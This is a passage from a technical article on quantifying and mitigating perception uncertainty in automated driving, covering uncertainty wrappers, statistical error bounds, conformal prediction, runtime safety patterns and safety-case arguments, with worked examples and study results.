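With $u_s = 1\%$ and $u_q = 1.7\%$, the result is 2.7%. A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives bounds for a German sign recogniser at 99.99% confidence. The bound is 100% at coordinates in New York, 0.2% in Mannheim on a dry day, and 1.7% in Mannheim in rain.

### How many frames a bound needs

Suppose the fresh recordings contain $n$ frames from one group and the detector gets all of them right. If its true error rate in that group is $p$ and the frames are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 99.9% confidence is the error rate at which this chance falls to 0.1%:

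$$(1-p)^n = 0.001, \qquad p = 1 - 0.001^{1/n}.$$

With no errors in 200 frames, the bound is 3.4%. Lowering it to 0.72% takes 956 frames without an error. With two errors in 200 frames, the observed error rate is only 1%, but the bound rises to 5.5%.

| Frames without an error | Bound at 95% confidence | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 956 | 0.31% | 0.72% | 0.96% |
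| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.09% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% takes about three times as many frames, whereas making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. A cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 gives a limit of 0.1%. To support that limit at 99.9% confidence, the team would need about 6,900 frames in a group where the detector reported an empty road and was right every time.

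The bound also depends on the number of groups. A tree with more questions describes each situation more precisely but has fewer frames in each leaf. If the team divides 10,000 error-free frames evenly among 50 groups, the bound rises from 0.07% to 3.4%.

### Voting over the frames of a traffic sign

A car usually sees the same object in many frames. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to such sequences in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign, and kept 392 series for calibration and 392 for testing. They added nine kinds of artificial defect, including rain, darkness and a steamed-up lens, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street maps. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test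 series and took ten successive frames from each version. They limited the trees to eight levels, required at least 200 calibration frames in each leaf, and computed the bounds at 99.9% confidence.

At each frame, the system output the sign with the most votes so far. This reduced the misclassification rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. The hypothetical car would need about a second to collect ten frames, during which it would travel 14 metres at 50 km/h.

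The new wrapper estimates the uncertainty of the vote. Its tree can split on rain and darkness, as before, and also on four features of the sequence: the share of frames that agree with the current vote, the number of frames, the number of different signs output so far, and the summed certainty of the agreeing frames. The lowest bound was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of cases. Without voting, the lowest bound was more than twice as high and covered about half as many cases.

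Groß and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the vote's uncertainty with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. A stated probability of 2% contributes 0.0004 if the output is correct and 0.96 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The last column gives the part of the calibration error that comes from understating the probability of an error.

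| Estimate for the voted output | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for the current frame only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the bounds for all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest bound so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest bound so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with sequence features | 0.0356 | 0 |

The original wrapper, applied to single frames without voting, scored 0.0661. Voting makes errors rarer and so easier to predict, which lowered the score to 0.0498 before the wrapper used any sequence features. This is about half of the improvement to 0.0356. The rest came from the sequence features, and two of them were enough to achieve it: the share of agreeing frames and their summed certainty.

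Multiplying the frames' uncertainties gives an acceptable-looking Brier score but by far the highest overconfidence. If ten frames each have an uncertainty of 7.89%, the product is about one in a hundred billion, but the vote was wrong in 3.69% of cases at the tenth frame. Multiplication assumes independent errors, but dirt on the lens or the sign affects every frame in the series, just as a gap in the training data makes two cameras miss the same person under an umbrella. Even if the errors were independent, the product would be the chance that all ten frames are wrong, and a vote can fail with fewer wrong frames.

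### Pedestrians and hard boundaries

A decision tree can assign very different error bounds to two nearly identical situations. If it splits on whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the bound jumps between 14.9 and 15.1 metres. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) looked for smoother alternatives in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. They simulated a German town in changing weather, with pedestrians crossing the road up to 25 metres ahead, and ran an existing object detector on the images. They used about 402,000 examples for calibration, at 99.99% confidence, and about 401,000 for evaluation.

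The alternatives included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, and fuzzy and soft trees, which send an example down both branches with different weights.

| Method | Brier score | Reported overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing is a trade-off and that the random forest's overconfidence makes it less attractive in many cases. The last column probably exaggerates the problem. The usual calculation groups all examples with the same estimate and compares that estimate with their error rate. A smooth method can give almost every example its own estimate, and a group of one has an error rate of 0% or 100%, so an estimate in between can look badly wrong. The soft tree's figures fit this explanation,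 because nearly all of its Brier score counts as calibration error. The Brier scores do not depend on this grouping, and they show little gain from the forest and a loss from the other two methods.

A better reason to keep the single tree is that each of its bounds applies to one group of frames in which the team has counted the errors. An average over several trees or branches is not based on the error count of any one such group.

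The study also bounded a different probability from the one a controller needs, which is the chance that a pedestrian is present when the detector draws no box. Every example contained a pedestrian, so the wrapper estimated the chance that the detector had missed a pedestrian who was present. Suppose 3% of frames contain a pedestrian, the detector misses the pedestrian in a tenth of those frames, and it never draws a false box. The probability that a frame without a box contains a pedestrian is then 0.003/(0.003 + 0.97), or about 0.3%.

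The simulator also supplied the distance to each pedestrian and how much of the body was hidden. A real car has neither value for a pedestrian it has missed, so its wrapper would have to rely on factors such as rain and light. Unlike a detector's own scores, these factors are available even for a frame without any boxes.

### Ensembles, prediction sets and rejection

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles under difficult conditions such as limited training data. Gerber and colleagues report that the results favoured wrappers, especially in those conditions. The two methods also use different information. An ensemble can react to an odd-looking image on a clear day, while a wrapper that uses only weather factors cannot. However, the disagreement between the ensemble's members is not an upper bound on the error rate.

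*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. In a simple version, the team takes 999 fresh labelled images and records one minus the probability the network gave the correct class for each. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. For a new image, the system calculates the same value for every possible class and outputs the classes whose values do not exceed the threshold. For the pedestrian detector, the set could contain "pedestrian", "no pedestrian", both or neither. If new images come from the same source as the 999, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time.

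That percentage is an average over all conditions. If 90% of the frames are from daytime and their sets are right 99% of the time, the average is 95% even if the sets for night frames are right only 59% of the time. *Conformal prediction* (2024) discusses the limits on guaranteeing coverage under particular conditions and introduces four methods that improve it in practice. In *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (2024), a tree divides the inputs into groups, each with its own guarantee, which makes the method similar to a wrapper.

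*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. The wrapper gave more reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to the input and best kept its coverage under particular conditions. A controller that must choose between braking and driving on can use a single probability more easily than a set that contains both answers.

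*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a different kind of wrapper that calculates several uncertainty measures for each output and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. In tests on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers, SPROUT rejected every wrong output in some cases. An analyst should compare that result with the number of correct outputs it rejected, since a monitor that rejects everything also catches every error. SPROUT does not give the probability that an accepted output is wrong, so it cannot replace a bound on that probability.

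According to Fraunhofer IESE, which helped develop the German specification DIN SPEC 92005, the document gives uncertainty wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements for quantifying uncertainty. The specification has been available since January 2024. The institute's *UncertAInty* project also contributes to an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

### Three causes and two kinds of uncertainty

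The distinction between input quality and model fit does not match the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kläs divides the error within model fit into bias and variance, which are epistemic, and irreducible error, which is aleatoric.

| Cause | Aleatoric example | Epistemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | A child behind a parked van on a clear day | The dinosaur costume |
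| Input quality | Heavy rain hides a person completely | A person is visible through the rain, but the training set had few rainy images |
| Scope compliance | A street lamp fails, in a car approved only for lit roads, and leaves a person in the dark | Snow covers the road, and all the training images are from summer |

The first column also depends on what the team measures. If the wrapper had a factor for hidden road areas, the case of the child behind the van would move from model fit to input quality, even with the same image.

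For these reasons, an analyst cannot copy a wrapper's output into the uncertainty column of the worksheet. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, where small neural networks identified blood cell types from laser measurements. In one blood sample, two cell populations overlapped on the chosen measurements, so only a new sample or different measurements would help. In another, the network was wrong and a human expert could have corrected it. The wrapper flagged cells in both samples, and the researchers had to look at plots of the cells to tell the cases apart.

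The team can use the groups to decide where to investigate. If the rainy group has a high error rate, the team can retrain the detector with more rainy images and count the errors again. Any drop in the error rate comes from reducing epistemic uncertainty.

### Testing the guarantee

The bound holds for a group on average. Suppose people under large umbrellas make up 1% of the pedestrians in the dry, bright group, and the detector misses half of them but only 0.2% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.7%, so a bound of 0.72% is correct even though a person under a large umbrella has only a 50% chance of being detected. The person in the dinosaur costume falls into the same group because the afternoon is bright and the lens is clean, so the wrapper would give that frame its lowest bound.

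Each bound also has a small chance of being too low. If a tree has 100 leaves and the confidence in each bound is 99.9%, the chance that at least one bound is too low is up to 10%. For 99.9% confidence in the whole tree, the team needs 99.999% for each leaf, which takes about two thirds more error-free frames.

The calibration recordings must have the same mix of situations as real driving. Suppose the tree has a group for dark, dry roads but no question about street lamps, and the detector errs in 0.5% of frames on lit streets and 10% on unlit ones. If a tenth of the night recordings are from unlit streets, the group's error rate is 1.45%. For a customer who does 40% of their night driving on unlit streets, the rate is 4.3%. Bounds calculated from artificial rain or simulated towns raise the same concern.

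The formula also treats every frame as independent evidence. In the blood study, the 2.3 million cells in the calibration set came from only 33 donors. The wrapper's range for the share of a cell type usually included the true share, but it was too narrow for some samples. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because cells from one sample are not independent. The traffic-sign study has the same weakness, since its calibration frames came from only 392 series. If each series counted once, even a calibration set with no errors would support a bound no lower than 1.7% at 99.9% confidence. The varied weather adds some information, so the right figure probably lies between 0.72% and 1.7%. Groß and colleagues found no overconfidence on their test frames, but those frames came from the same collection.

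Scope is the weakest part of the guarantee. The wrappers in the traffic-sign and blood studies had no scope model, because all the data came from within the scope. A check of location or date is simple, but it covers only the limits that someone anticipated. The scope can also change over time in the same location. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a recogniser tested the year before was partly out of date.

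For unforeseen changes, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes methods that compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. These methods need a number of inputs for a reliable comparison. In one example, Fraunhofer IESE used batches of 50. At ten frames per second, filling a batch would take five seconds, in which the car would travel 69 metres. This may be fast enough to detect fog or a camera knocked out of position, but a person in a costume who appears in only a few of the 50 frames would hardly change the distribution. If the monitor misses the change, $u_s$ stays near zero and the combined bound stays low, regardless of the detector's real error rate.

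## Choosing a mitigation for each kind of uncertainty

A bound on the error probability helps the controller decide whether to rely on an output, but engineers still have to find out how to make the error less likely. Before release, they can change the training data, the labels, the network or the sensors. On the road, the car can only change its behaviour, such as by slowing down, keeping more distance, braking or handing over control.

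### Diagnosis by intervention

At design time, the team should identify the kind of uncertainty by changing one thing and counting the errors again, because the uncertainty scores alone are weak evidence. *JUCAL* suggests that a large epistemic share could mean that more training examples would help. In its tests on six text datasets, larger training sets lowered the epistemic estimate on all six for large ensembles and on five for small ones. But it also describes both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates as noisy and hard to compare across datasets.

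Suppose the team has 200 test recordings of people beyond the reach of the headlights and 200 of people in costumes. After each change, the team retrains the detector, resets the threshold so that the car makes the same number of needless stops, and counts the people the detector missed. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Missed beyond the headlights | Missed in costumes |
|---|---|---|
| None, retrained three times | 178 to 183 | 150 to 158 |
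| Twice as many ordinary recordings | 180 | 153 |
| 500 staged recordings of the same situation | 179 | 22 |
| Several people relabel the training images | 181 | 152 |
| A larger network | 180 | 151 |
| A thermal sensor | 14 | 61 |

The first row shows how much the count varies by chance. Staged recordings remove most of the costume errors, so the camera images contained enough information and the gap was in the training data. The test costumes must differ from the staged ones, or the network may only have memorised a few outfits. Beyond the headlights, only the thermal sensor helps, which suggests that the camera image doesn't show the person.

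The sensor also finds many of the people in costumes, because a warm body can look familiar in a thermal image even in unfamiliar clothes. A drop in errors after adding a sensor therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty was aleatoric. The team should try staged recordings first, since they will usually cost less as well.

Young proposes a statistical test for uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove. A significant fall in epistemic uncertainty as ordinary data accumulate rules out such uncertainty, but a flat curve does not confirm it, because slow learning also looks flat in a small sample.

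Collecting different data can reduce epistemic uncertainty far more than collecting more of the same data. In Young's noisy two-region problem, no amount of data from the first region lowers the epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats, but ten labelled examples from the second region reduce it to 0.006 nats or less.

The team also has to decide what counts as one training example. *JUCAL* points out that repeated measurements of the same patient can be treated either as new examples or as extra inputs for one example. The same choice applies to the extra frames the car gets from a higher frame rate. They are more data if each frame is an example, but if each encounter with a pedestrian is an example, they are extra inputs and can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

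### Matching the result to a remedy

| What reduces the errors | Remedy |
|---|---|
| More recordings from the same source | Keep collecting until the gain no longer justifies the cost |
| Recordings from a different source | Stage or seek out the missing situations |
| Relabelling by several people | Correct the labels and settle borderline cases in the labelling manual |
| A larger or different network | Change the type of model |
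| A new sensor | Fit it, or test whether a better lens or brighter headlights would do |
| Nothing the manufacturer can afford | Narrow the operating domain, lower the speed, or accept the remaining risk and record why |

Brando and colleagues also suggest that when uncertainty is mainly epistemic, the family of models may be too restrictive. They add a third case, in which many inputs look unlike the training data. The inputs may have changed since training, for example because someone replaced the camera, so the team should check for this before redesigning the network.

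Some remedies affect both kinds of uncertainty. *JUCAL* states that reducing noise lowers aleatoric uncertainty directly and epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because the model then learns more from each example. If relabelling helps, the team knows that the labels were a problem but not which kind of uncertainty they caused. Extra input features typically raise epistemic uncertainty, so a team that adds a thermal sensor has to repeat the tests with more data.

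### Four patterns for acting on uncertainty

The car still needs a rule for handling the uncertainty that remains after release. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) describe four such rules in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*. Each operates between the learned component and the part of the system that uses its output.

| Pattern | Input | Rule |
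|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | One value and the probability that it is wrong in the dangerous direction | If that probability exceeds a fixed limit, use a safe default |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | The same | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation |
| Safety margin selector | A distribution over possible values | Choose a value cautious enough to meet a fixed limit |
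| Adaptive safety margin selector | The same | The same, with a limit that depends on the situation |

Their example is a vehicle following another. If the leader's tyres grip the road well, it can brake hard, and the follower needs more distance. The dangerous error is therefore to estimate the leader's friction coefficient $\mu$ too low. With both vehicles at speed $v$, the required distance is

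$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2g\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the follower's reaction time, $a$ its highest acceleration during that time, $b$ the braking it can guarantee and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. (This assumes that grip, not the brake system, limits the leader's braking.) A system without a friction estimate has to assume the highest possible value, here 1.1. At 70 km/h, lowering the assumed value from 1.1 to 0.9 lengthens the leader's stopping distance from 17.5 to 21.4 metres, so the follower can drive 3.9 metres closer.

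Suppose the component estimates 0.64 on a wet road, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the acceptable probability of an underestimate is one in 100,000, the margin selector chooses 0.85, and if it is one in a million, the selector chooses 0.88. A supervisor instead receives one value, say 0.80, which is too low with a probability of about 0.07%. This probability exceeds both limits, so the supervisor discards the estimate and uses 1.1.

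### Results of the vehicle-distance simulation

Groß and colleagues simulated speeds of 60 to 80 km/h in weather ranging from dry to icy. They assumed that a human supervised the vehicle half of the time, and accepted a risk of one in 100,000 with supervision and one in a million without it. The table gives the average required distance for two reaction times.

| Method | 0.1 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
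|---|---|---|
| Always assume the highest friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| One uncertainty estimate fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortened the distance by about 29% with the fast reaction and 13% with the slow one. It saved 4.3 metres in both cases because friction affects only the last term of the formula. The fixed-limit margin selector saved 4.0 metres, so passing on the whole distribution matters far more here than adapting the limit.

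The gain depends on an accurate component. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the patterns did no better than the worst-case assumption. The simulation also uses the exact distribution of the errors, including the one-in-a-million tail, which no manufacturer knows. To support a limit of one in 100,000 with an uncertainty wrapper at 99.9% confidence, a team would need about 690,000 independent, error-free frames in a single group. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) warns that estimated uncertainty is often so high that a system would take remedial action too frequently.

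Groß and colleagues leave open how to handle errors that persist over time or affect several components at once. They also cite a warning in the automotive standard ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements become too lenient.

Other engineers have adopted the idea. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) includes the four patterns under the name "value overriding". In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the controller infers a set of states that could explain an observation and acts on the riskiest one.

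The invented car could use a margin selector for distance, where the dangerous error is an overestimate. The detector places the child at 31 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, when the true distance is 20 metres. With the probability of a dangerous error limited to one in 100,000, the selector would choose 24.6 metres. The car would brake earlier than without the margin, but the limit would not hold, because the reported standard deviation leaves out the network's epistemic uncertainty about children.

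A missed pedestrian is harder to handle this way. A larger gap to the vehicle ahead takes up only a little more road space, but the safe default when a "no pedestrian" result is uncertain is to assume that a pedestrian is present, which makes the car brake when no one is there. The car therefore needs a milder response to this uncertainty, such as a lower speed.

### When to slow down and when to hand over

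Slowing down suits an ambiguous scene that will become clearer as the car approaches. Suppose the headlights reveal a person in dark clothes only from 10 metres, the detector needs half a second, and the car brakes at 8 m/s². To stop in time, its speed $v$ must satisfy $0.5v + v^2/16 \le 10$, so the car can travel at no more than 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) measures this trade-off in a simulation where a learned agent drives a truck across a junction with a blocked view. An agent trained for the best average result crossed in 15.8 seconds and collided in 10.8% of runs. An agent trained to improve the average of the worse half of outcomes slowed down near the obstruction, crossed in 24.0 seconds and collided in 0.1% of runs. The simulated cars did not brake for the truck, which makes collisions more common than on a real road.

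To test the agent under epistemic uncertainty, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 metres per second, the limit in training, to 25. Collisions increased sharply. They then had the agent switch to a backup rule whenever its ensemble's estimates differed too much. The rule was to stop the truck before the junction if that was still possible. Collisions fell to almost zero, although more runs ended without the truck getting across.

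They also tested both scores together in dense traffic. A strict limit on the aleatoric score alone prevented every collision in the test, but the average crossing took 71.1 seconds. Combining a looser aleatoric limit with an epistemic limit also prevented every collision and cut the average to 48.9 seconds, even though both scores triggered the same backup rule.

When the input is unfamiliar, a fallback makes more sense than waiting, because later frames go through the same network with the same gap in its training. The fallback should not depend on that network. In the invented car, the driver could be the fallback, but a handover takes time, so the car should slow down while it signals the driver to take over.

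The name of an uncertainty score is a poor guide to choosing a mitigation. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) describes a system that shifts control from a learned policy to a rule-based one when "epistemic" uncertainty is high. The score measures the spread among the best candidate paths, and the paper attributes that spread mainly to unpredictable traffic. Switching to cautious rules is reasonable in such traffic, but a team that relied on the name might collect more training data, which cannot remove uncertainty about drivers' choices that the inputs do not determine.

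Planners can also leave more room around the uncertain parts of a scene. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a network to estimate how uncertain each point on its road map was, and rejected paths through uncertain areas. On recorded driving scenes, one planner's collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.17%, and the share of planned positions outside the drivable area fell from 1.39% to 0.80%. But the collision rate over the first second of the path rose from 0.07% to 0.10%.

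Some uncertainty needs no mitigation. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) weighs uncertainty by how much resolving it would improve the driving plan, which would let a car ignore an ambiguous figure on a balcony. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) addresses uncertainty about another driver's behaviour. Its planner first chooses actions that reveal more about that driver, then focuses on its own task as further information becomes less valuable.

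### Acting on total uncertainty

If the separate aleatoric and epistemic scores fail the retraining checks, the controller should use total uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that systems that must make a prediction whatever data they have often treat the two kinds alike. Using the total makes little difference when the car would respond to both kinds in the same way. The expected loss from braking or continuing depends on the probability that a pedestrian is present, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

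Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, used a single score to control the speed of a real racing car. The score was the entropy of a network's prediction when classifying the bend ahead. The car drove at the requested speed when entropy was below 2.2, then at 90%, 80% and 60% of that speed as entropy rose. At 2.6 the system cut the throttle completely. The car sometimes nearly stopped in tight or ambiguous sections of a normal course, and it did so often on a track with fallen and randomly placed cones.

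The only evidence is speed traces, which show that the car slowed down but not that it made fewer mistakes. A near-stop is harmless on an empty race track but could cause a rear-end collision on a city street. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore argues that a runtime monitor should intervene only when necessary. Simple rules can also bring little benefit. One in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) raised a simulated driving score by 1.7%.

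### Does knowing about uncertainty help a driving agent?

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* A simulated agent had to drive 150 metres while following two cars that kept braking. It could accelerate or brake but not steer, and its input was a simplified map of the road from above. The researchers made some cars disappear from the map for short periods. They gave one agent exact information about which kind of error was present and withheld it from another.

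| Average over 60 test runs with changing errors | Not informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 58.33% | 33.33% |
| Length of a run | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
| Distance travelled | 132.8 m | 115.9 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Distance to the car in front | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |

The informed agent drove about a third faster but completed 25 percentage points fewer runs. It also completed fewer runs in each of the other four test conditions, including the one with correct perception. According to the abstract, the agent generally finishes faster while accounting for risks, but its short runs don't prove efficiency, because a collision ends a run early. The results don't separate collisions from other failures, but the short runs suggest that many of the informed agent's failures were collisions.

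The reward probably explains much of this. An agent earned three to five points for each metre of progress. If it failed, it lost 50 points and whatever it could still have earned. The 50-point penalty was therefore equal to the reward for only 10 to 17 metres of driving. An agent with such a reward can use better information to take more risks. The study appears to compare one trained agent of each type, so another training run might give a different gap. It does show that even perfect information about perception errors doesn't guarantee safer driving.

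*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty during training to decide when a learning agent should receive expert advice. It treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the agent could still improve with more experience of similar situations.

### Two rows from deviation to remedy

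| Step | Person beyond the headlights | Person in a dinosaur costume |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | No box, and the car drives on | No box, and the car drives on |
| Test result | Only the thermal sensor reduces the misses much | Staged recordings remove most of the misses |
| Kind | Aleatoric for the present camera | Epistemic, and more ordinary driving does not help |
| Remedy before release | Fit a thermal sensor, or exclude unlit roads and enforce the exclusion | Record many kinds of unusual clothing and keep some for testing |
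| Response on the road | Without the sensor, at most 33 km/h on any unlit road the car may use | Slow down and alert the driver if a score flags the input |
| Remaining risk | People whom the sensor misses or the headlights reveal too late | Outfits that neither the team nor the score recognises |

A light sensor can trigger the speed limit for unlit roads, so the limit applies even when the detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence. The costume response has no such independent trigger, so the car drives on at full speed if every score stays low. This makes the work before release more important for the costume row.

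### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose the team decides that the misses beyond the headlights are epistemic. It has 1,000 training frames of dark roads, 30 of them with a person whom the camera cannot see. It adds 1,000 staged frames and puts a test dummy in half of them. The images all look the same, so the network can at best learn the new share of frames with a person or dummy, (30 + 500)/2,000 = 26.5%.

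If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the estimated chance of a pedestrian is above 4.8%. The estimate is now above that threshold, so the car brakes on every such road. The real chance is still 3%, so 97 of every 100 stops are needless. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss of each decision rises from 0.6 to 0.97. This would look like a complete success in a test that counted only missed pedestrians, so the team has to compare detectors at the same number of needless stops.

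The opposite mistake is to call the costume errors aleatoric. The team might then accept them as unavoidable and leave the same fixable gap in every car. Or it might buy the thermal sensor, which still misses 61 of the 200 people in the invented test, when the staged recordings would have reduced the misses to 22 without new hardware.

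## Supporting the safety case and updating it in operation

Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to convince an assessor that its remedies are sufficient. It does this with a *safety case*, a document that connects claims about the system's safety to evidence. The National Academies describe UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to develop one because it requires engineers to support every safety claim with evidence and logical reasoning. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this reasoning an assurance argument and cite an international definition that also requires it to state its assumptions.

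### Claims that a safety case can carry

Burton and Herd write the main claim about a learned component as a contract. Let $A$ be the assumptions about the input and $G$ the guarantee about the output. The component is acceptably safe if

$$P(G \mid A) \ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion and every input counts as often as it occurs on the road. For the pedestrian detector, $A$ could be a clean lens on a lit urban road, and $G$ a box within half a second around anyone in the car's path. The formula doesn't cover what happens when the assumptions fail, so the safety case needs two more claims besides a bound on the error rate.

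| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| In stated conditions, the detector errs in at most 0.1% of frames | Error counts from an uncertainty wrapper's calibration recordings | Customers drive in a different mix of situations |
| The car notices when it leaves those conditions | Tests at dusk, under failed street lamps and in snow | The check depends on the camera that has the problem |
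| After a warning, the car reaches a safe speed in time | Track tests, including drivers who do not react | Real warnings come later than those in the tests |

The National Academies point out that the check in the second row will make errors of its own if it relies on a learned component. A light sensor avoids this problem when checking for unlit roads, but it cannot detect snow.

*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) compares an uncertainty score with the diagnostic checks that engineers use for hardware faults. Such a check needs a list of faults, a measurement of how many it detects (its *diagnostic coverage*), and a defined reaction. "Missed object" is too broad for the list, so a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle would be separate faults.

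Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in a million encounters. The score flags 90 of these misses, and the car slows down in time in 81 of the flagged cases, which leaves 19 people in danger. If the score flags only 30% of misses involving unfamiliar clothing, 100 such misses leave 73 people in danger, even if the car responds to flags just as reliably. A single coverage figure for all misses would hide this difference.

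Aravantinos and Schlicht also argue that a continuous score matters for safety only when it is used to decide whether a fault is present. This is true of a warning, but a component that selects a safety margin uses the whole distribution of a distance estimate.

A warning must also come early enough. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) say in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* that a detector for out-of-distribution inputs has to recognise novelty that raises the risk, and do so in time for the system to reach a safe state. If a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and braking takes about 12 metres, the remaining 13 metres leave about 0.9 seconds in total for the detector, the score and the controller.

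Eilers and colleagues studied ensembles of agents that choose actions. These agents may also disagree because two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on either side. To avoid false alarms in such cases, the researchers subtract the disagreement in the most similar familiar situation. In a safety case, an alternative explanation like this is a *defeater*, a reason why a claim might be wrong. The team gains confidence in the claim by ruling defeaters out.

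### Ontological uncertainty

A list of faults contains only those someone has thought of. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, use *ontological uncertainty* to mean complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. Their example is a universe of two planets. An observer who records only how often each planet appears in each region of space has aleatory uncertainty about where a planet is at a given moment. If there are too few observations, the observer also has epistemic uncertainty about those frequencies. If an undiscovered third planet pulls on the other two, the observer has ontological uncertainty, and the model's predictions will be wrong until someone adds that planet.

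Their driving example is a camera system that recognises cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something the designers did not include. The table gives the assumed probability of each result.

| Actual object | "Car" | "Pedestrian" | "Car or pedestrian" | No object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
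| Unknown | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The frequencies of the objects express aleatory uncertainty. The "car or pedestrian" column represents epistemic uncertainty about the classifier's performance and is not one of its real outputs. The "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty. That row adds up to only 90%, apparently by mistake. Even so, unknown objects account for 0.07 of the 0.1105 total probability of "no object", or about 63%. Adding the missing 10% to the "no object" column would raise the share to 66%.

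The weak point is the assumption that 10% of objects are unknown, since nobody can directly measure the frequency of things they have not thought of. Including a row for unknown objects does make the team discuss them. Gansch and Adee also concede that the boundary between ontological and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. The dinosaur costume was an ontological gap for the team until someone thought of costumes. Once the worksheet has a row for costumes, the remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and staged recordings can reduce it.

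Gansch and Adee sort the ways of dealing with uncertainty into four groups, which they adapt from an older scheme for faults.

| Means | Methods | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Simple designs and a restricted operating domain | Exclude unlit roads |
| Removal | Safety analysis before release and observation afterwards | Add costumes to the worksheet and retrain |
| Tolerance | Redundant sensors and components that report uncertainty | Add a thermal sensor, and slow down after a warning |
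| Forecasting | Estimates of the uncertainty that remains | Estimate how often new causes of error will appear |

They would start with prevention, because it makes further measures unnecessary. For ontological uncertainty, they prefer removal during use to tolerance, which they consider poorly suited because engineers can build only what they already know into the car.

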